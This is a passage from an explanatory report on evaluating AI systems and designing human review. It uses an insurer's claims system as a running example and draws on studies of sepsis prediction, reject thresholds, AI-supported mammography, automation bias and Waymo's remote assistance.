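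Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled faulty tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Recent models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which would be a serious problem for an insurer.

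The researchers left safety out of their overall score so that a good average could not offset a rare catastrophe. They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. The study includes no models released since mid-2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. Deployers can check any model's consistency by running their own cases several times.

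### A sepsis model that varied between hospitals

A system that passes a careful test in one place may fail the same test elsewhere. Patients with sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many American hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

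Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital that found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that the tool raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and a patient with an alert had only a 12% chance of having sepsis.

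Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct answer. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the federal health agencies' definition. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

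*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) then showed how much the model's measured accuracy depended on the timing of its scores. Timing matters because a warning is of little use to a doctor who has already begun treatment. Across 77,582 stays at the same hospital, the model's AUC was 0.87 using every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, using only scores from before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, much as the skin-cancer model relied on doctors' ink marks.

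The original model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, so the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found was a fair guide this time.

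No hospital could safely have copied another's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to respond to scores of 14 or more out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait for a score of 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's cutoff, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. At the cutoffs that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients with alerts did not have sepsis.

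The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the system caught about 42% of cases there, not 60%.

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. They also report a weakness in their own test. The new model was already sending alerts to doctors, which may have prompted the antibiotics and blood cultures that the study used to identify sepsis. In that case, the alerts would have helped cause the model's predictions to be counted as correct. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without sending alerts, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

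### A test protocol

The insurer has no such constraint before launch, because its clerks are still processing every claim. It can test the system on past claims first, then silently on new ones.

The test needs a random sample from a whole year, including storms and holidays, to estimate the overall success rate. It also needs a targeted sample for every slice that has its own minimum standard and for every serious hazard on the insurer's list. The insurer can use the targeted samples to estimate the overall rate only if it weights them.

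As with the targeted tests, the engineers should not see these claims beforehand, and each new attempt needs fresh ones. Even with fresh claims, a system with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the insurer should limit the number of attempts or demand a stricter result each time.

The insurer must also check the answers it grades the system against. If it used the clerks' past decisions, 5% of which are wrong, a perfect system would score 95% and a system that copied the clerks' mistakes would score 100%. Published benchmarks have similar problems. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' accuracy significantly and made their stated confidence look better justified.

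Experienced adjusters should therefore decide the test claims without seeing what the system or the clerk decided. They should also recheck some claims that the system appeared to get right, because if they recheck only its apparent errors, every correction will raise its score.

A few hundred of the claims should go through the system several times, some with reworded instructions or a simulated software fault. These repetitions measure consistency and robustness, but they do not enlarge the sample. If the system handles 200 claims correctly five times each, the rule of three still applies with n = 200, not 1,000, because runs of the same claim are not independent.

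The last stage is shadow running, in which the system processes live claims alongside the clerks but nobody acts on its decisions. It receives claims as they arrive, with missing pages and this month's forms, and its output cannot influence the clerks' decisions. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a sepsis model that records its scores without showing them to doctors.

Shadow running also makes it cheap to compare the system with the clerks. Suppose only the system is wrong on 2% of claims, only the clerks are wrong on 4%, and both make the same mistake on 1%. They then disagree on 600 claims a day. If an adjuster judges 100 of these, at a cost of $200, without knowing which decisions were the system's, the system should be right about 67 times, which is strong evidence that it is better. The adjuster also has to check a sample of the claims on which they agree, because the mistakes they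 share never appear among the disagreements.

A month of shadow running will include few claims of a type that arrives mainly in flood season, so the insurer may need to extend the run or use archived claims for that type. Shadow running also cannot show how people respond to the system, because customers do not receive its letters, fraudsters cannot learn what it lets through, and adjusters do not yet have a reason to trust it too much.

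## Choosing which cases the system may decide alone

A system that passes its tests will still make errors, and the insurer can review only some of the system's decisions. To choose which ones to review, the insurer needs a score that indicates how likely each decision is to be right, such as the system's stated confidence or a second model's rating of the answer. The insurer then has to set the release threshold, the score above which the system may decide alone.

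### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the system has probability p of being wrong about a claim. Releasing its decision without review costs $50 × p on average. A review costs $2, and if reviewers have a catch rate of 80%, meaning that they notice and correct 80% of the system's errors, the other 20% still cost $50 each. Assuming that reviewers never spoil a correct decision, a review is worth its cost when

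2 + 0.2 × 50p < 50p

2 < 0.8 × 50p

p > 2/(50 × 0.8) = 0.05

The insurer should therefore escalate a claim when the chance of an error exceeds 5%. In general, the cutoff is the cost of a review divided by the product of the error cost and the catch rate. If reviewers caught only half the errors, the cutoff would rise to 8%, because each review would save less on average.

This is a version of a rule that C. K. Chow published in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a system declines to decide a case when its probability of being right is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. For the insurer, a review costs $2 and prevents an average loss of $40 when there is an error, so c is 2/40, or 0.05, and the system needs to be more than 95% likely to be right to decide a case alone.

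The cost can also vary by case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If an error on a large claim would cost $5,000, the cutoff for that claim is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. By the rule of three, the insurer would need about 6,000 large claims without an error to show that the system is that reliable, so it may be simpler to send every large claim to an adjuster.

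Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff a case falls. The insurer would release a claim whether the system was 96% or 99.9% likely to be right, so the probability estimates only need to be accurate near the 95% cutoff.

### Errors and coverage

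The insurer can work out what would happen at each threshold by comparing the system's scores with the correct outcomes in a shadow run. Suppose it ranks a day's 10,000 claims by certainty and finds that the 2,000 least certain contain 210 of the 300 errors. If reviewers checked those 2,000, they would catch 168 of the errors and miss 42. The unreviewed claims would contain another 90, so 132 errors would remain. These would cost $6,600 and the reviews $4,000, for a total of $10,600.

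| Claims escalated | Errors among them | Coverage | Released-error rate | Errors left after review | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 3.0% | 300 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 90% | 1.7% | 180 | $11,000 |
| 2,000 | 210 | 80% | 1.1% | 132 | $10,600 |
| 4,000 | 260 | 60% | 0.7% | 92 | $12,600 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 0% | None released | 60 | $23,000 |

A risk-coverage curve plots the released-error rate against coverage. Here, 15% of the first 1,000 claims and 6% of the next 1,000 contain errors, both above the 5% cutoff. Only 2.5% of the following 2,000 contain errors, so reviewing those claims costs more than it saves.

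Returns diminish like this whenever the score ranks claims well. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes a result of Chow's that quantifies the effect. If errors and rejections are both measured as shares of all cases, the slope of the curve relating them equals the threshold. Escalating 100 more claims therefore removes about five errors from the released group at a 5% threshold, but only about one at a 1% threshold.

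The cheapest threshold may still release too many errors. If the insurer had promised its regulator a released-error rate of 0.7%, it would have to escalate 4,000 claims, which would cost $2,000 a day more than the cheapest threshold in the table.

### Why calibration is not enough

The savings depend on the score's discrimination, which is how well it ranks correct decisions above wrong ones. If the insurer chose the 2,000 claims for review at random, only about 60 would contain errors. Reviewers would catch 48 of those, and the total cost would be $16,600 a day, more than the cost of reviewing nothing.

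A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its actual success rate. If a calibrated system assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 of them will be right. A system that gets 97% of an insurer's claims right and assigns 97% confidence to every claim would be perfectly calibrated, but the insurer couldn't use its scores to choose which claims to review.

The opposite problem is easier to fix. Suppose the system states 99% confidence in the 2,000 claims that contain 210 errors and 99.9% in the rest. The ranking is useful, but the stated confidence is far too high, so a 95% threshold would release every claim. After comparing the scores with real outcomes, the insurer can raise the threshold to 99.5%. Moving the threshold does not help if the score ranks claims badly, because the score then lacks the information needed to separate them.

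Confidence scores are always estimates in practice, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns against applying Chow's rule as if they were exact. The insurer can test calibration by adding up the stated chances of error and comparing the total with the results of an audit. If the 8,000 released claims have an average stated chance of error of 1.1%, they should contain about 90 errors. If the audit suggests twice as many, the system is overconfident, and the insurer should set its threshold using the measured error rate.

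### The cheque reader

Banks were already dividing work this way in the 1990s. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe a neural-network system that read the amounts on several million business and personal cheques a day. In a test on machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and misread 1%.

Its coverage was therefore 83%, and about 1.2% of the amounts it released were wrong. The system could reject a cheque when its confidence was low, so bank staff had to read only about one cheque in six. Its success rate of 82% would be poor for a system that had to read every cheque.

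### Certifying a threshold

A threshold may do best in a sample just by chance. If the insurer tries many thresholds on the same claims and picks the one with the best result, that threshold's released-error rate will probably be higher in use than it was on those claims.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a procedure that allows for this. They designed it for systems in which one model proposes an answer, a second model scores it, and the first can revise it several times. The procedure has five steps:

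1. Before collecting data, the organisation sets a limit on the released-error rate, decides how much risk it will accept of approving a rule that breaks the limit, and lists the candidate rules. Each rule combines a threshold with a maximum number of attempts.
2. It runs the system on a random sample of cases, assigning each case to a threshold at random. Experts judge the answers that pass.
3. For each rule, it calculates how likely the experts would be to find so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. This probability is the p-value of an exact binomial test.
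4. It corrects the results for the number of rules tried.
5. Of the approved rules, it uses the one with the highest estimated coverage. If it approves none, people handle every case.

The random assignment matters because the system revises each answer until it passes, so a stricter threshold may release a different answer to the same question. If the insurer's system decides each claim only once, one expert judgement of that decision can be used to assess every threshold that would release the claim.

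Suppose the limit is 5% and experts find no errors in 100 released answers. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of this would be 0.95^100, or 0.006. If they find one error, the chance of a result at least this good is

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 = 0.037

Either result is good enough if the insurer tests a single threshold and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly approving it. Testing five thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck, as repeated attempts at the acceptance test do.

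The Holm correction prevents this. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5, or 0.01, the next smallest with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is too large. The threshold with no errors passes, with a p-value of 0.006. The threshold with one error has a p-value of 0.037, so it fails unless the other four thresholds have all passed. Cho and Sun use a weighted version, which makes it somewhat easier to approve rules that allow the maximum number of attempts.

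The number of expert judgements needed depends mostly on the margin between the true error rate and the limit. The insurer's cheapest threshold releases errors at a rate of 1.1%. If the insurer tests only that threshold, it needs about 130 judgements for an 80% chance of approving it against a 5% limit, but about 1,300 against a 2% limit. Cho and Sun prove that the number grows with the inverse square of the margin, and that no way of choosing which answers to judge can avoid this. In their simulations, the number rose from 600 to 16,300 as the margin shrank from five percentage points to one.

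They tried the procedure on 8,495 questions about financial reports, which require finding figures in tables and calculating with them. The system had up to ten attempts at each question. Accuracy rose from 54% on the first attempt to 89% on the tenth, so if every final answer had been released, 11% would have been wrong, which is above the 5% limit. Releasing only answers that scored at least 0.90 or 0.95 several times in a row would have answered 77% to 87% of the questions, but 5.7% to 8.2% of those answers were wrong, which is still above the limit.

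With 1,000 expert judgements, the procedure approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions, and coverage averaged 2.5%. With 5,000 judgements, coverage averaged 24%, and the released-error rate was about 1.2%. The procedure nearly always chose the rule that released an answer whenever the second model gave it a perfect score.

The procedure covered only a quarter of the questions, but an organisation makes the 5,000 judgements just once. If each cost the insurer $2, they would cost $10,000, and an insurer that had been reviewing all its claims would then save about $4,800 a day on reviews, minus the cost of the errors it released. The study simulated the experts' judgements using the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, so it does not show how well the procedure works when experts disagree.

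The guarantee also applies only while the system and the mix of cases stay the same. If a supplier updates either model, the insurer has to collect new judgements.

### Equal accuracy, unequal review

A supplier's accuracy figure is a poor guide to how much review a system will need. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared systems by the share of cases that people must review to reach a given reliability. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations.

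The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent could answer yes or no, or report that the data were missing or medically ambiguous. It also stated its confidence.

The researchers chose a threshold for each system using half of the audits, then tested it on the other half. A system qualified if the agent and its reviewers together were at least 76% reliable, judged by the lower end of a confidence interval. To allow for luck in choosing the threshold, the researchers aimed five points higher, at 81%, on the first half. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds chosen with this margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

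GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of the audits right on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.68 against 0.60. Even with less review, its combined reliability was higher, at 85.6% against 82.8%. Accuracy and this AUC were almost uncorrelated across the 16 systems, so a deployer has to measure both.

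Confidence scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones didn't always reduce the amount of review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's scores separated its answers better, but 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Many of Qwen's answers had the same stated confidence, so its nearest workable threshold overshot the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and it could meet the target only if every answer was reviewed.

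The weakest part of the study is its treatment of reviewers, because no one reviewed the escalated audits. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of them correctly, regardless of difficulty. They also calculated the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each system would still qualify, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4.

If the 90% assumption is correct, having people review every audit would be more reliable than any of the partly automated arrangements. Using the agents would save labour but reduce accuracy somewhat, and a hospital would have to decide whether that was acceptable. The 76% target seems too low for most clinical uses, because it would allow errors in almost a quarter of audits.

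### Learning to defer

Some claims are hard for both the system and the adjusters, so sending them to a person achieves little. In learning to defer, a research area that Chatrath and colleagues draw on, a system learns when to decide a case and when to pass it to a person. That choice can depend on how well the person is likely to do as well as on the system's own chance of error.

Suppose an error costs the insurer $50 and an adjuster's time costs $2 per claim. If the system has a 20% chance of being wrong about a leaking roof and an adjuster has an 18% chance, passing the claim on reduces the expected cost of errors by only $1 (2% of $50), so the insurer should let the system decide. If the chances for a claim form in two languages are 6% and 1%, passing it on reduces that cost by $2.50, so the insurer should escalate it, even though the system is much more likely to be wrong about the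 roof.

With these costs, a claim is worth passing to the adjuster when the system's chance of error exceeds the adjuster's by more than 2/50, or four percentage points. Chow's rule with a single catch rate would escalate both claims, because the system's chance of error on each is above the 5% cutoff.

The data is hard to get. To learn how often adjusters are wrong about each type of claim, the insurer needs other experts to check their work, and the error rates can change when experienced staff leave. It would be simpler to measure the catch rate for a few broad types of claim and calculate a separate cutoff for each. Either way, the insurer needs to test the resulting rule on fresh claims, as with any other threshold.

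### Setting reading effort by risk: the MASAI trial

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could show which mammograms needed only one. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

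The AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the first group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, which made up 7.2% of the group. The radiologists could see the score, and for mammograms scoring 8 or more, the system also marked suspicious areas.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
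| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If the extra cancers found at screening were dangerous, there should be fewer interval cancers.

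*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

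This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark can provide, because real radiologists used the scores and the researchers followed the women for two years. It does not show that AI can clear a mammogram alone, since every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist. It also cannot show how much of the benefit came from the allocation of readings and how much from the marks on the images. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women whose mammograms the system had flagged as extra-high risk, so they did not simply follow it.

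A Norwegian proposal goes further. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a study of 30,724 past examinations, which found that AI triage could cut radiologists' reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If two radiologists read each scan to begin with, cutting their reading by more than half means that some scans are read by no radiologist. Screening would be fully automated for those women, and a study of past scans is weaker evidence for doing that than a trial would be.

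More trial evidence is coming. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that the British EDITH trial had begun recruiting and would invite nearly 700,000 women.

### How thresholds fail

A threshold catches only errors on which the system's confidence is low. If its confidence is as high on the garages' phone photographs as it was on their PDF files, it will release all 40 daily errors on those claims without review. KataGo was similarly confident of winning shortly before it lost.

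Harder cases can have a similar effect. Cho and Sun looked separately at 1,676 of the more difficult financial questions. Among answers that reached a score of 0.90 on the first attempt, 13% were wrong, compared with 25% of those that reached it only after revision. Repeated attempts had therefore produced more wrong answers that the second model accepted. Requiring a perfect score kept the error rate to 1.5%, but covered only 18% of the questions.

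The insurer should therefore have some escalation rules that don't depend on the score. It could send documents in an unfamiliar format to an adjuster until it has tested the system on enough examples of that format. Cases with no score should also be reviewed. In MASAI, the software failed to analyse 342 mammograms in the AI group, and these received standard care.

A software update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a commercial system on past scans. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A hospital that kept the same threshold after the update would be changing its policy, in this case probably for the better. Neither version gave the top score to more than about 45% of the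 interval cancers, so the update did not help with the cancers that screening had missed.

A single threshold can also widen the gap in error rates between groups of customers. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's daily claims are in Spanish and the system gets 40 of them wrong, a rate of 4%, compared with 2.9% for other claims. Suppose also that its confidence is no higher on the Spanish claims it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If the insurer escalates 200 of the Spanish claims, it will catch only about eight of the 40 errors.

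| | Spanish claims | Other claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate before any review | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Claims released | 800 | 7,200 |
| Errors released | 32 | 58 |
| Released-error rate | 4.0% | 0.8% |

The overall released-error rate is still 1.1%, so a test on all claims together would not reveal the problem. The other customers get almost all the benefit of review.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. The insurer could likewise set a stricter threshold for refusals than for payments. Separate thresholds would not help with the Spanish claims, though, because the scores do not show which decisions are wrong. The insurer would have to improve the system or review all of these claims.

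Under Chow's rule, the insurer would not review them all, because their 4% error rate is below the 5% cutoff. Reviewing them all would cost about $320 a day more than it saved. The cost calculation will not produce similar accuracy for all customers, so if the insurer wants that, it has to set a minimum success rate for each group in the acceptance standard.

Escalation also changes which claims people review. The insurer's system is wrong on 10.5% of the claims it escalates, compared with 3% of all claims, and many of the escalated claims are hard for people too. A catch rate measured on ordinary claims may therefore overstate how many of these errors adjusters will catch, even before allowing for fatigue, time pressure and automation bias. Reviewing the 2,000 least certain claims would still save money as long as adjusters caught more than about 38% of the errors in them.

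The plan is more sensitive to the cost of a review. If difficult claims took longer and each review cost $5 instead of $2, reviewing 2,000 of them would bring the daily total to $16,600, more than reviewing none. The cutoff would rise to 12.5%, and the insurer would do better to review only the 1,000 least certain claims, for a daily total of $14,000. The insurer should therefore time its adjusters on the claims the system would escalate, which it can identify during the shadow run.

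## Designing human review that catches errors

The insurer's cheapest plan costs $10,600 a day if adjusters catch 80% of the 210 errors in the 2,000 claims they review. If they caught only 40%, they would miss 126. Including the 90 errors in claims that nobody reviews, 216 would remain and cost $10,800. The reviews would still cost $4,000, bringing the total to $14,800, almost as much as the $15,000 a day that the errors would cost without any review. Below a catch rate of about 38%, the reviews would cost more than they save.

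A lower catch rate also means that fewer claims are worth reviewing. At 40%, the cutoff for escalation rises from a 5% to a 10% chance of error. Only 6% of the second thousand claims contain errors, so the insurer would do better to review only the first thousand, for a total of $14,000 a day.

These figures hold only if adjusters never change a correct decision. The system gets 1,790 of the 2,000 claims right. If adjusters wrongly changed 2% of those 1,790 decisions, they would add about 36 errors a day, at a cost of about $1,800. With a 40% catch rate, the review would then cost more than it saved.

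### Why people miss a machine's errors

Automation bias is understandable in adjusters because checking a decision takes effort, and an adjuster who approves everything will be right about nine times in ten, even on the escalated claims. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output gets harder to check. An adjuster is therefore more likely to approve a wrong invoice if verifying it takes a phone call to the garage than if the figures on the page don't add up.

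People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses the effect as a shift in the searcher's criterion, meaning how much evidence someone needs before reporting a target. *The message matters* cites research that also found the effect among expert mammographers in a clinic.

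Improving the system can therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. If the insurer halved the system's errors, adjusters might miss a larger share of the rest because errors would be rarer. Escalation helps by concentrating errors in the cases people review, but it helps less when targets are very rare. In a comment quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe supposes that 0.4% of women at a screening have cancer. If AI removed half of the scans, the share with cancer among the rest would still be only 0.8%.

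The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several of these difficulties in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before modern AI. She considered industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. When little happens on a screen, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour, so the system needs an alarm. Someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

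Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use. The operator has to act when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than running the system normally. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

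Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to approve the decisions of a computer installed because it decides better than they do. If human judgement is not good enough to make these decisions, the person monitoring the computer has no good basis for rejecting one and faces "an impossible task".

The half-hour limit applies less directly to adjusters, who have to act on every claim instead of watching a quiet screen. The argument about skill applies fully, and recent evidence supports it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may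 explain part of the drop.

The "impossible task" is the most debatable part of Bainbridge's argument. A reviewer can be less accurate than the system overall and still catch some of its errors if the two tend to make mistakes on different cases.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

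| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect a catch rate, and only the most experienced group exceeded the insurer's break-even point of 38%. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, though, because the first column includes any help the right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to a real product. Nearly a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. Errors that frequent should make people suspicious, so reviewers of a more accurate system might catch an even smaller share of its errors.

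In the British study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the national breast screening programme judged 60 cases, then judged them again six weeks later with a real AI product marking suspicious areas. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. In the 14 cases where the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

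False alarms had no such effect. Among the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Perhaps readers can easily dismiss a marked area once they inspect it, but search less carefully when the AI marks nothing. Both results would also follow if readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round, and ten readers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

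AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers suggest vendors set their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. But extra marks slow reading, as median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

False alarms can mislead people with less experience reading scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each of these figures comes from only 30 readings.

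Training people to be critical of AI does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 23 percentage points.

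### When people improve on the system

People can miss many errors without making the result worse overall. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

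The combination of people and AI beat both, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI to begin with, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. On hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

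Giving clerks the final say on every claim could lower the insurer's accuracy, because clerks get 95% of claims right and the system gets 97%. On the 2,000 escalated claims, however, the system gets only 89.5% right, so having adjusters review them could raise accuracy if the adjusters do better than that on the same claims.

The experiments predate current models, and better AI will outperform people on more tasks, making the unfavourable case more common. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their average gain was small enough to be due to chance, so they only weakly support dividing the work instead of sharing each decision.

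### Waymo's remote assistants

Human help can also turn a correct action into an error, as a case from Austin, Texas, shows. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it can request advice from a person, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Agents answer requests from one car after another without watching or driving any of them, and each car can use or reject the advice.

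Waymo's agents respond to questions, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit on monitoring doesn't apply to them. But like the plant operators Bainbridge described, they have very little information when they have to act quickly. Operators used to arrive up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for the process, while the agents typically deal with a car for only seconds.

Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about remote assistance in February 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* has five main findings:

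- None of the seven would disclose how often its staff help the vehicles.
- Only Waymo used staff abroad. About half of its agents were in the Philippines.
- Only at Waymo did a substantial share of agents lack a US driving licence. Those abroad need a local one.
- The average one-way delay between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300.
- Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident involving a Waymo cast doubt on this.

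The companies replied that their systems remain in control. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that if nobody responds to a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should still be able to make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo wrote to Markey that its agents abroad are trained in local road rules, and that a delay matters far less when someone is advising the car than when someone is steering it. Waymo called the frequency of requests a trade secret and "not material", because the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

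Waymo's other figures limit how much help its cars could be getting. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave 400,000 rides a week, so agents could spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average. That is too little time for a remote worker to accompany every passenger, but enough to give ten ten-second answers per ride. As with Just Walk Out, outsiders cannot judge how automated the service is until the company publishes the share of cases that people influence.

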